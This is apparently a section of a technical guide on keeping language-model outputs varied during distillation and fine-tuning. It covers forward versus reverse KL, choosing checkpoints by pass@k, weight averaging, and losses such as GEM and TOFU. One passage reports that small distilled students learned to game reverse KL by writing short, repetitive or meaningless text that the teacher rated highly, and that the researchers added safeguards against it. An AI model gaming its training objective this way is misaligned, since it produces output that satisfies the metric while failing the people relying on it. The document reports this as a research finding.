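Let $p$ be the teacher's next-token distribution and $q$ the student's. With soft labels, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's logit for token $k$ by $\eta(p_k - q_k)$. With a token $r$ sampled from $p$ as the label, the change is $\eta(\mathbf{1}[k=r] - q_k)$. Because $r$ is $k$ with probability $p_k$, the two changes are equal on average.

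In the example below, the teacher gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the student gives each token 0.25, and the step size is 1.

| Training signal | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's full distribution | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Sample is token 1 (40% of draws) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sample is token 2 (30%) | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
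| Sample is token 3 (20%) | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Sample is token 4 (10%) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Average over samples | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

No single sample gives a change close to the correct one. The squared error, summed over the four tokens, averages 0.70, while the squared size of the correct change is 0.05. In general, the average squared error equals one minus the teacher's collision probability, so sampling is noisiest where the teacher's output is most varied.

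Averaging over 14 tokens sampled independently for the same context would bring the average squared error down to the squared size of the correct change. Most contexts in SFT data occur only once, so the averaging has to come from similar contexts. Training for several epochs doesn't help, because it repeats the same sampled token and pushes the student toward certainty in it. With soft labels, the student settles at the teacher's probabilities.

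However, soft labels still give the teacher's probabilities only along a single text. If the teacher's story begins "The keeper", the student learns how likely "storm" was after "The", but not how a story that begins "The storm" would continue.

### Whose text, and which divergence

The contexts can come from text the teacher wrote or from the student's own samples. Using the student's samples is called on-policy distillation. A student trained only on text from people or other models is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which trains the student using the teacher's feedback on sequences the student generated.

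The team must also choose how to measure the gap between the two distributions. Minimizing forward KL is the same as minimizing cross-entropy on the soft labels. The alternatives are reverse KL and a blend called the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their mixture $m = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

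After rescaling, the blend approaches forward KL as $\lambda$ approaches 0 and reverse KL as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL because the KL divergence between two distributions over complete responses equals a sum of token-level divergences, averaged over text from the first distribution. Reverse KL over complete responses therefore requires text from the student, and forward KL requires text from the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman point out that a loss that compares the models token by token can use either divergence with either source of text.

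### Why a limited student drops options under reverse KL

Suppose a student is too small to distinguish two contexts, so it must use the same distribution in both. The word "lamp" is a good continuation in either, while "keeper" and "storm" each suit only one.

| Distribution | "lamp" | "keeper" | "storm" | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first context | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
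| Teacher, second context | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Student with the lowest forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| Student with the lowest reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.6 |

The forward KL student's distribution is the average of the teacher's two distributions. It covers every option, but in the first context it produces "storm" 25% of the time, compared with the teacher's 1%. Reverse KL heavily penalizes giving probability to tokens the teacher rarely produces, so the best student's distribution is the square root of the product of the teacher's two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. Most of its probability goes to the option that is reasonably likely under the teacher in both contexts.

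Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used this difference to argue for reverse KL in *MiniLLM*. They said that a small student cannot represent everything a large teacher might write, and that forward KL makes it produce text the teacher would almost never produce. With reverse KL, they argued, the student can concentrate on the teacher's main options and get those right.

Reverse KL can also make a limited student more varied than its teacher. Suppose "lamp" is not an option, and the teacher gives "keeper" and "storm" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 in one context and 0.02 and 0.98 in the other. Under either divergence, the student gives each word a probability of 0.5, which makes it far more varied than the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman found both narrowing and widening in a one-layer model with 64 tokens. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's until there were too many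 contexts to fit or the teacher's distributions were too spread out, and then raised it above the teacher's.

Blending forward and reverse KL did not always give an intermediate result in this small model. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as $\lambda$ shifted the blend toward reverse KL. At convergence, entropy dropped abruptly at some value of $\lambda$, so a small change in $\lambda$ could have a large effect.

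### When the two divergences agree

If the student can represent the teacher's distribution exactly, forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum of zero when $q = p$. Li and colleagues note that because tokens are discrete, both are fairly easy to optimize when properly estimated, and lead to the same solution. The optimum differs from $p$ only if the loss also contains an entropy term. With reverse KL and an entropy term of weight $\gamma$, the best $q_k$ is proportional to $p_k^{1/(1+\gamma)}$, which flattens the teacher's distribution as a higher temperature would. Forward KL with the same term raises the probability of very unlikely tokens more. For example, if the teacher gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.01% and $\gamma$ is 0.1, that token ends up with about 0.023% under reverse KL and 0.044% under forward KL.

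*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the equivalence assumes enough capacity and exact optimization, and that both are rare in practice. The gradients show why optimization matters even for a large student. Under reverse KL, a step changes the logit of token $k$ by

$$-\eta\, q_k\left[\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right].$$

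The factor $q_k$ makes the correction tiny for any token to which the student gives almost no probability. Suppose the four-token teacher above gives a token a probability of 0.2, and the student gives it 0.001 and divides the rest among the other tokens in the teacher's proportions. A forward KL step of size 1 raises the token's logit by 0.199, while a reverse KL step raises it by 0.0055, about 36 times less. If a student starts out narrow, reverse KL training may end before such tokens regain much probability.

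Zucchet and Linderman prove that the two gradients are nearly equal when the student is close to the teacher, whichever text supplies the contexts. But the two models' probabilities must be close in relative terms for every token, including rare ones, which a low average KL does not guarantee.

### MiniLLM and generalized knowledge distillation

Gu and colleagues distilled GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models into smaller students using reverse KL on mostly student-written text. They first fine-tuned each student in the ordinary way on about 12,500 human-written examples from the Dolly dataset. GPT-4 then scored answers to held-out Dolly prompts. The LLaMA-7B student got 76.4% of the reference answers' score, compared with 73.7% for a student trained with soft labels on the human text, 73.6% for one trained on the teacher's responses, and 73.0% for one trained on the human text alone. The 13B teacher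 got 79.0%. These results don't isolate the effect of reverse KL, because the source of the text and several other training details also changed.

Gu and colleagues report a negligible loss of diversity, but their measurements can't support that claim for repeated samples from the same prompt. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the responses was 99.0% for the reverse KL student, 99.5% for the student fine-tuned on human text and 99.3% for the teacher. A student that gave the same response every time to a given prompt could also score well on this metric. Gu and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the student could give several distinct responses to one prompt, arguing that one correct response is enough for many applications.

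The student can also lower its reverse KL without writing better text. Gu and colleagues found that, without safeguards, their small GPT-2 students learned to write repetitive, short or meaningless text that the teacher assigned a high probability. To prevent this, they sampled tokens from a mixture of 80% the student's distribution and 20% the teacher's, and corrected for the loss's preference for short responses. Without the length correction, the validation score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, fell from 27.4 to 17.4.

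One result suggests that the choice of divergence matters less when the student can cover the teacher's options. All the distillation methods scored about the same on prompts whose reference answers were at most five tokens long. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because the student could represent most of the possible answers. But all the methods scored poorly on these prompts, probably because the training responses were mostly long.

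GKD compares the divergences more directly. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, summarizes GKD's results on translation, summarization and arithmetic. Reverse KL gave the best performance and the lowest diversity, forward KL gave the opposite, and the Jensen–Shannon blend fell between them.

### Separating the divergence from the source of text

On-policy distillation might narrow outputs because the student learns from its own text, or because the method usually uses reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman tested these explanations separately by distilling post-trained Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, combining each divergence with each source of text. They then measured the average next-token entropy of the student's responses to MATH500, a set of held-out problems.

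Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for all three teachers and both sources of text. On-policy training, which uses the student's own text, gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's text, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. So reverse KL, rather than on-policy training, caused the low entropy. A team that wants on-policy training and more variety can use forward KL on the student's text.

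The teacher's size made almost no difference, probably because the three teachers had almost the same entropy and had learned from the same larger models. Each curve comes from a single run. The experiment measured only token entropy, not how many distinct correct solutions each student could produce.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) examines where the loss of diversity occurs. In a small simulation with three random seeds, a student trained with reverse KL did not settle on a stable set of ten most likely tokens when the teacher had high entropy, but did when the teacher had low entropy. The paper also compares token entropies in language models and attributes the students' loss of diversity to reverse KL. As *One Symptom, Three Levers* explains, the proposed remedy keeps reverse KL at every position and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is high.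 This should help the student keep several plausible tokens where the teacher does, without spreading probability where the teacher is nearly certain.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* also cites DPH-RL, a study in which reverse KL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k. That study concerns reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about distillation from a separate teacher.

The most useful comparison for choosing between soft labels and sampled text would train the same student on the same teacher responses, once with the sampled tokens and once with the full distributions, and count the different good answers among repeated samples. None of these experiments makes that comparison. We can predict from the gradient calculation that soft labels would preserve more variety, especially over several epochs, but not how much more.

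### Access, storage and truncation

Many teachers are available only through services that return text, with at most a few token probabilities. Even with full access, storing the probabilities for 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would take 30 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. The alternative to storing them is to run the teacher during training.

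The two models must normally share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the teacher's tokenizer treats "lighthouse" as one token and the student's divides it into two, the models' probabilities refer to different choices and can't be compared position by position. Most of the experiments above avoided the problem by using a teacher and student from the same model family.

One form of on-policy distillation uses less compute because it uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student sampled. Training makes that token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The gradient is correct on average if the log ratio of the two probabilities is treated as a fixed reward. Zucchet and Linderman show that differentiating the sampled log ratio instead gives an average gradient of zero, so the student would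 learn nothing from the teacher.

*Influence-Directed Distillation* warns that noise in the single-token method can reduce diversity and make entropy collapse early. Rare tokens are especially vulnerable because the method uses the teacher's probability for a token only when that token is drawn. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.001, this happens in about one draw in a thousand.

Another compromise uses only the $k$ most likely tokens. Storing 100 per position, with their identities, would reduce the 30 terabytes to about 60 gigabytes, but the effect on variety depends on how the program handles the rest of the probability. Suppose it keeps only the first two of the teacher's four tokens, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3:

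- If it rescales both models' probabilities for those two tokens to sum to 1, the student learns only their ratio. A student with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03 for the two tokens would have zero loss, although 93% of its probability is elsewhere.
- If it puts all other tokens in one "tail" category, the student learns that they should total 0.3, but not how to divide it.
- If it rescales only the teacher's probabilities and treats them as a complete target, the student learns to give the other tokens nothing, and the effective number falls from 3.3 to 2.0.

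Zucchet and Linderman tested the first two methods in their one-layer model. When they kept the student's top $k$ tokens, the tail category raised entropy more as $k$ shrank, while rescaling left it roughly unchanged early in training. When they kept the teacher's top $k$ tokens, the early pattern was reversed. A team that changes $k$ to save memory should therefore measure diversity again.

Soft labels cannot restore variety that the teacher has lost, because even complete, noise-free probabilities describe only the teacher's distribution. Training with forward KL may give a student with limited capacity higher entropy than its teacher, but the extra probability comes from errors in fitting the teacher and won't necessarily go to the answers people would give.

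## Deciding how long to train, and averaging weights afterwards

After choosing its data, teacher and training signal, a team has to decide when to stop training. Teams often keep the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. By then, the model may have lost much of the output variety it had earlier in the run.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@k move together. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises with $p$. Their averages over many problems can move in opposite directions, but only if the model gets better at some problems and worse at others.

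Suppose an early checkpoint solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3, while a later one always solves five of them and never solves the other five.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.997 |
| Late | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The late checkpoint is better for a user who asks once, but the early one is far better for a program that samples 16 answers and tests them. Narrowing can cause this difference. If further training puts nearly all the probability for each problem on one answer, the success rate on that problem approaches 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong.

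### Ten epochs of school mathematics

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned the models for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded examples from GSM8K or MATH, then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving during training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Gemma's solutions to each GSM8K problem also became more alike in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and embeddings, so its reasoning narrowed as well as its answers.

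The fall in pass@k was sometimes small. With the best temperature for each checkpoint, Qwen's pass@8 was 0.76 at its best checkpoint and 0.74 at its last. Tuning the temperature probably hides part of the fall, because a higher temperature partly compensates for narrowing.

The effect was also milder when Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of DeepSeek-R1 solutions in mathematics, science and coding. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, pass@1 rose steadily and pass@k never fell, though pass@16 and pass@32 improved more slowly from about the third epoch. The model's size, the data and the test all differed from the first experiment, so any of them could be the reason.

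### The spread of success rates

Let $\rho$ be the model's success rate on a randomly chosen test problem. Dang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1-\left(\left(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\right)^{k/2}.$$

The first term inside the brackets is the square of the average failure rate, which the paper calls bias. The second is the variance of success rates across problems. During SFT the average failure rate fell, but success rates moved toward 0 and 1, so the variance rose.

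The formula is exact for pass@2 but can be very loose for larger $k$. For the late checkpoint in the ten-problem example, it gives an upper limit of 0.996 on pass@16, but the true value is 0.50. A histogram of success rates is more informative, because pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on how many problems have a rate near zero. Pass@16 is 81% for a problem with a 10% success rate and 15% for one with a 1% rate.

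### Why later training did not recover the loss

*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that reinforcement learning and self-improvement (training a model on its own outputs) did not restore pass@k. In the longer paper, reinforcement learning continued to raise Qwen2.5-0.5B's pass@1 on GSM8K, but pass@k at larger $k$ sometimes fell further.

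Dang and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem that has several equally good actions and one bad one. The reward is the same for every good action, but each time the model samples one, training makes that action more likely. Without a KL penalty, the model eventually chooses a single good action every time. With the penalty, the good actions keep their original proportions if a basic policy-gradient method converges. Suppose SFT gives two correct methods probabilities of 0.57 and 0.03, and an error 0.40. Reinforcement learning with the penalty can make the error less likely, but the first method will still be 19 times as common as the second.

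The loss of diversity can also spread between problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared answers generated during reinforcement learning with the same number of samples from the starting model. The trained models gave fewer distinct answers, even on training problems they had not yet solved. Since unsolved problems gave no reward signal, the researchers conclude that the narrowing carried over from solved ones.

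Reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@k, though. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1 in the models it compared. Those values of $k$ may be too small to reveal the loss of rare solutions.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to average the weights of two checkpoints from the same run:

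$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{late}}.$$

They adapted this from WiSE-FT, a 2022 method that averages a fine-tuned model with its pretrained starting point. For the mathematics runs, they used the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch as the early one. Averaging requires no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either checkpoint.

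For some mixing proportions, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. An equal mix generally worked well. When the researchers used a majority vote or a reward model to choose among several of Gemma's answers to each MATH500 problem, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint. Averaging the third- and fifth-epoch checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model also raised pass@1 and pass@k on AIME 2024.

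Reinforcement learning also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged weights instead of the last checkpoint. Starting from the checkpoint with the highest pass@4 beat starting from the last one, but it did not beat starting from the averaged weights.

On GSM8K, Dang and colleagues sampled Gemma's ordinary checkpoints at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, and none matched the pass@k of the final weight-averaged model. A high temperature made success rates less extreme but lowered average accuracy, whereas weight averaging made success rates less extreme and raised average accuracy.

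The invented example below suggests one reason for the difference. It assumes that averaging weights has roughly the same effect as averaging logits, which is plausible only if the two checkpoints are close.

| Source of the answers | First good method | Second good method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Late checkpoint at temperature 2 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
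| Average of the two sets of logits | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The late checkpoint gives the second good method and the error the same probability, so a higher temperature raises both equally. The early checkpoint gave the good method a higher probability than the error, and averaging restores part of that difference. The example does not explain why averaging also raised pass@1, and Dang and colleagues do not establish the reason.

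Their data suggest that the last checkpoint often still ranked the right answer near the top, but gave it too little probability to appear in a few samples. Qwen's four most probable final answers included the right one on 81% of problems, while four ordinary samples included it on only 65%.

### More passes or more examples

"Training longer" can mean training repeatedly on the same responses, which pushes the model's probabilities for them toward 1, or training on new responses from the same source, which should not have this effect.

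In most of the experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), two epochs on half of the examples gave higher accuracy than one epoch on all of them, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs gave better results than two after SFT, but worse results after reinforcement learning. In one comparison on MATH-500, a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained on unrepeated data was 5 points behind one trained on repeated data after SFT, but 5.9 points ahead after reinforcement learning. The learning rate also differed in some of these comparisons.

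Training on long reasoning traces may require repeating examples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 steps in each of three runs. Eight epochs on 2,500 examples beat one epoch on 20,000 examples with the same batch size. Eight epochs on all 20,000, with batches eight times as large, did better still. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that repetition helped across several models and data sources. These comparisons measured performance, not output diversity, so they do not show how much the extra epochs reduced diversity.

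Aphale and Liu (2026) varied only the number of epochs in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and then gave each checkpoint the same reinforcement learning. The entropy in the table is for the first token of the response, and all figures are averages over three runs.

| SFT epochs | Entropy | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
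|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

Entropy fell by almost half, but pass@10 before reinforcement learning rose slightly, unlike in Dang and colleagues' runs. Pass@64 stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. The harm from long SFT appeared only once reinforcement learning began. Aphale and Liu emphasize a larger gap, in the highest pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning, which fell from 0.81 for one epoch of SFT to 0.48 for 5.8 epochs.

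Their reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. With groups of eight, more than half provide no training signal once the success rate drops below 8.3%. The 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint's success rate fell to 2% in one run. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B also lost about half its entropy during SFT, but it started reinforcement learning with success rates of 35–41%. All its checkpoints finished with a pass@10 between 0.84 and 0.88.

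Other studies disagree about the best stopping point, and no fixed number of epochs suits every model and task. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed when it started from SFT epoch 1 or 16, so the team used epoch 8. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained models to navigate screens, got the highest reward by starting from the first of five epochs. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), results after reinforcement learning improved until about 3,000 SFT steps and remained robust after that. In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), three starting checkpoints finished within 0.7 points of one another on geometry problems.

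### Learning rate and low-rank training

The evidence on learning rates concerns forgetting more than diversity. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that lower rates better preserved the abilities of four models with about a billion parameters each. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found the same in much smaller models, but also that lower rates needed more steps to reach the same loss. After equal numbers of steps, a lower rate may look better only because the model has learned less, so a team should compare learning rates at equal held-out loss.

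Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices to each one, which limits how the model can change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming examples and counted the distinct outputs among 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The base model produced the most distinct outputs, LoRA produced fewer, and full fine-tuning produced the fewest. The paper calls this measure coarse, since two programs that differ only in formatting count as distinct. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, reports that LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning but is more sensitive to the learning rate.

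LoRA does not prevent narrowing. Outputs still narrowed in Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs and in Klypa and Cherednichenko's Alpaca experiments, which both used forms of LoRA.

### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

1. **Save checkpoints.** Save the full weights at the end of every epoch, with a few extra checkpoints in the first. Keep the early ones until the end, since averaging needs them.

2. **Sample each checkpoint.** Draw at least 64 responses to each of several hundred held-out problems, at the temperature that users or the reinforcement-learning stage will use. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 2 correct out of 64, the estimate of pass@16 is 0.44, whereas putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.40.

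3. **Plot the results.** Plot pass@1, pass@16, held-out loss and diversity among correct responses against the number of training tokens, and include the starting model. Draw a histogram of success rates for each checkpoint.

4. **Decide when to stop.** Continue while pass@1 is rising and pass@16 is not falling. If they diverge, train until pass@1 levels off, average the last checkpoint with an early one, and compare the result with the best single checkpoints. If users will see only one answer and variety doesn't matter to them, choose by pass@1 alone. If every checkpoint is too narrow, a loss that limits the model's confidence may help more than a different stopping point.

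5. **Test candidates for reinforcement learning.** Discard any checkpoint that has both a lower pass@1 and a higher held-out loss than another. Rank the rest by pass@64, estimated from about 256 samples, and start short pilot runs from the best two or three and from an averaged model. Stop any pilot in which most groups of attempts are all correct or all wrong.

The ranking in the last step follows Kang and colleagues. When they varied the number of examples and epochs, the rank correlation between pass@1 after SFT and pass@1 after reinforcement learning was 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral. The correlations rose to 0.95 and 0.92 when they used pass@64 after SFT instead, and to 0.94 and 0.90 when they used held-out loss. However, held-out loss is not a fair way to compare checkpoints trained on different datasets.

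The pilot runs are necessary because Aphale and Liu found that pass@64 hardly differed among their Qwen checkpoints. They suggest checking entropy before reinforcement learning, but their threshold of 0.18 would flag the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had the highest final pass@10 in the table.

Pass@k also measures only whether a model finds a correct answer, not how many kinds of correct answer it can give. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model once with reinforcement learning and once with SFT on its own correct solutions. Both versions had a pass@32 of about 0.97 on GSM8K, but the share of distinct three-word sequences among correct solutions was 0.44 after reinforcement learning and 0.51 after SFT. For stories, advice and other responses that no program can check, a team should instead measure the embedding distance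 among responses that pass a quality threshold at every checkpoint.

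## Choosing a loss function that preserves output diversity

Cross-entropy keeps pushing the reference token's probability toward 1, however high it already is. Early stopping limits that push for the whole model, whereas a modified loss can weaken it at individual tokens. Most of these losses use the same data and require little extra compute.

### How GEM works

Li and colleagues built GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization) from a simple rule. At each position, if the model's most likely token is already the reference token, nothing changes. Otherwise, the training step lowers the most likely token's logit and raises the reference token's logit by the same amount. These updates therefore stop once the reference token is the most likely, and the other tokens keep their remaining probability.

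For actual training, Li and colleagues softened the rule with a controller distribution $c$, a sharpened copy of the model's own next-token distribution $\pi$:

$$c_k = \frac{\pi_k^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{1/\beta}}.$$

At every step, the program computes $c$ from the current model, holds it fixed, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{GEM}} = -\log \pi_r + \sum_k c_k \log \pi_k,$$

where $r$ is the reference token. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of token $k$ by $\eta(\mathbf{1}[k=r] - c_k)$, which is the cross-entropy update with $c$ in place of $\pi$. If $\beta$ is 1, the two updates are identical. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the controller puts all its probability on the likeliest token, which gives the simple rule again. Li and colleagues used 0.7.

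Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the reference token. A GEM step of size 1 changes their logits by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, compared with −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10 for cross-entropy. GEM lowers the logit of the most likely token more than cross-entropy does, and that of the least likely token less.

If a context has several references, training settles where $c$ equals their frequencies $q$ in the data. The model's own distribution is then proportional to $q^\beta$, which is flatter than $q$. For example, frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the effective number of responses rises from 1.9 to 2.3. GEM's target distribution is therefore more varied than the data. This compensates when training would otherwise make the model too narrow, but it produces too much variety when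 ordinary SFT would already have matched the data.

Most SFT contexts have only one reference token, so the data distribution is one-hot and flattening it changes nothing. With $\beta$ at 0.7, GEM still pushes that token's probability toward 1, though more slowly. Li and colleagues' proof about the optimum doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every response has nonzero probability in the data.

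### What GEM achieved on Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on about 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of model-written responses. GEM needs no second network and adds about 2 gigabytes of memory to a run that uses more than 100.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy on held-out examples | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, single attempt | 32.7 | 32.6 |
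| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Chat win rate against GPT-4, single response | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 by a reward model | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| Average drop on six general benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

The paper's introduction reports gains of 5 points in chat and 8 in code, and an 83% smaller drop on general benchmarks. The detailed results support smaller figures of 3.1 points, 7 points and 80%, respectively.

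Entropy rose by about 80%, but the diversity of the responses rose much less. Li and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of 100 prompts and found that the average embedding distance between responses was 0.139 after training with cross-entropy and 0.154 with GEM, an increase of 11%. Two other remedies, weight decay and random noise in the input embeddings, left entropy at 0.41 and 0.43.

The best-of-32 win rate rose steadily as $\beta$ fell from 1.0 to 0.7, where it reached 50.4, then slipped to 50.1 at 0.6. The formula and these results show that a smaller $\beta$ preserves more variety, contrary to one appendix that describes values near 1 as strong regularization.

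### The connection with temperature

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed on temperature-scaled probabilities. Their scaled loss is $-\beta \log c_r$, where $c$ is no longer fixed, so training also differentiates through it. Since $c$ is the softmax of the logits divided by $\beta$,

$$\frac{\partial(-\beta\log c_r)}{\partial z_k} = -\beta\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbf{1}[k=r]-c_k\right) = c_k - \mathbf{1}[k=r],$$

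which is GEM's gradient. A team can therefore implement GEM by dividing the logits by 0.7 in the training loss, multiplying the loss by 0.7, and sampling later from the undivided logits. Li and colleagues' experiments used a slightly different version that weights tokens almost equally, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

If both runs converged perfectly, a GEM model would match a cross-entropy model sampled at temperature 1/0.7 (about 1.43), so changing the sampling temperature would have the same effect as changing the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that GEM can still produce a different model because real SFT runs stop before they converge.

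One likely difference between GEM and sampling a cross-entropy model at a higher temperature is in contexts that fine-tuning hardly affects. Suppose the base model gives two good continuations probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35 and an error 0.05. GEM leaves these probabilities unchanged. Sampling a cross-entropy model at temperature 1.43 changes them to 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09, which nearly doubles the error rate in a context that didn't need more variety.

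### Focal loss, TOFU and λ-PR

Focal loss comes from computer vision, where it helps a model learn rare classes. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the reference becomes more likely:

$$L_{\text{FL}} = -(1-\pi_r)^\gamma \log \pi_r.$$

For a single reference token, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(\pi_r,\gamma) = (1-\pi_r)^\gamma - \gamma\,\pi_r(1-\pi_r)^{\gamma-1}\log\pi_r.$$

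Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU (tempered focal loss), applies this multiplier to GEM's gradient:

$$L_{\text{TOFU}} = -g(\pi_r,\gamma)\,\beta\log c_r,$$

where training treats $g$ as a constant. They chose $\gamma = 3$ for both losses and $\beta = 0.8$ for TOFU.

The calculation below shows how much a step of size 1 raises the reference token's logit when three other tokens share the remaining probability equally.

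| Reference's probability | Cross-entropy | GEM, β = 0.7 | Focal loss | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

All four losses push the model strongly toward the reference when it assigns the reference a low probability. They differ mainly in how quickly this push weakens as the probability rises. With focal loss and TOFU, it has almost disappeared by a probability of 0.9.

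The λ-PR loss of Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, has a hard cutoff. At position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, it multiplies cross-entropy by

$$w = \lambda^{(t-1)/T}\;\mathbf{1}[\pi_r \le \delta]\;\frac{\pi_r}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\pi_r}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\alpha\lambda^{1/T}}{1-(1-\alpha)\lambda^{1/T}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between quality and diversity. Tokens with probability above the cutoff $\delta$ contribute nothing, and very unlikely tokens contribute little, which limits the influence of noisy references. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\lambda^{1/T}$ is 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.82.

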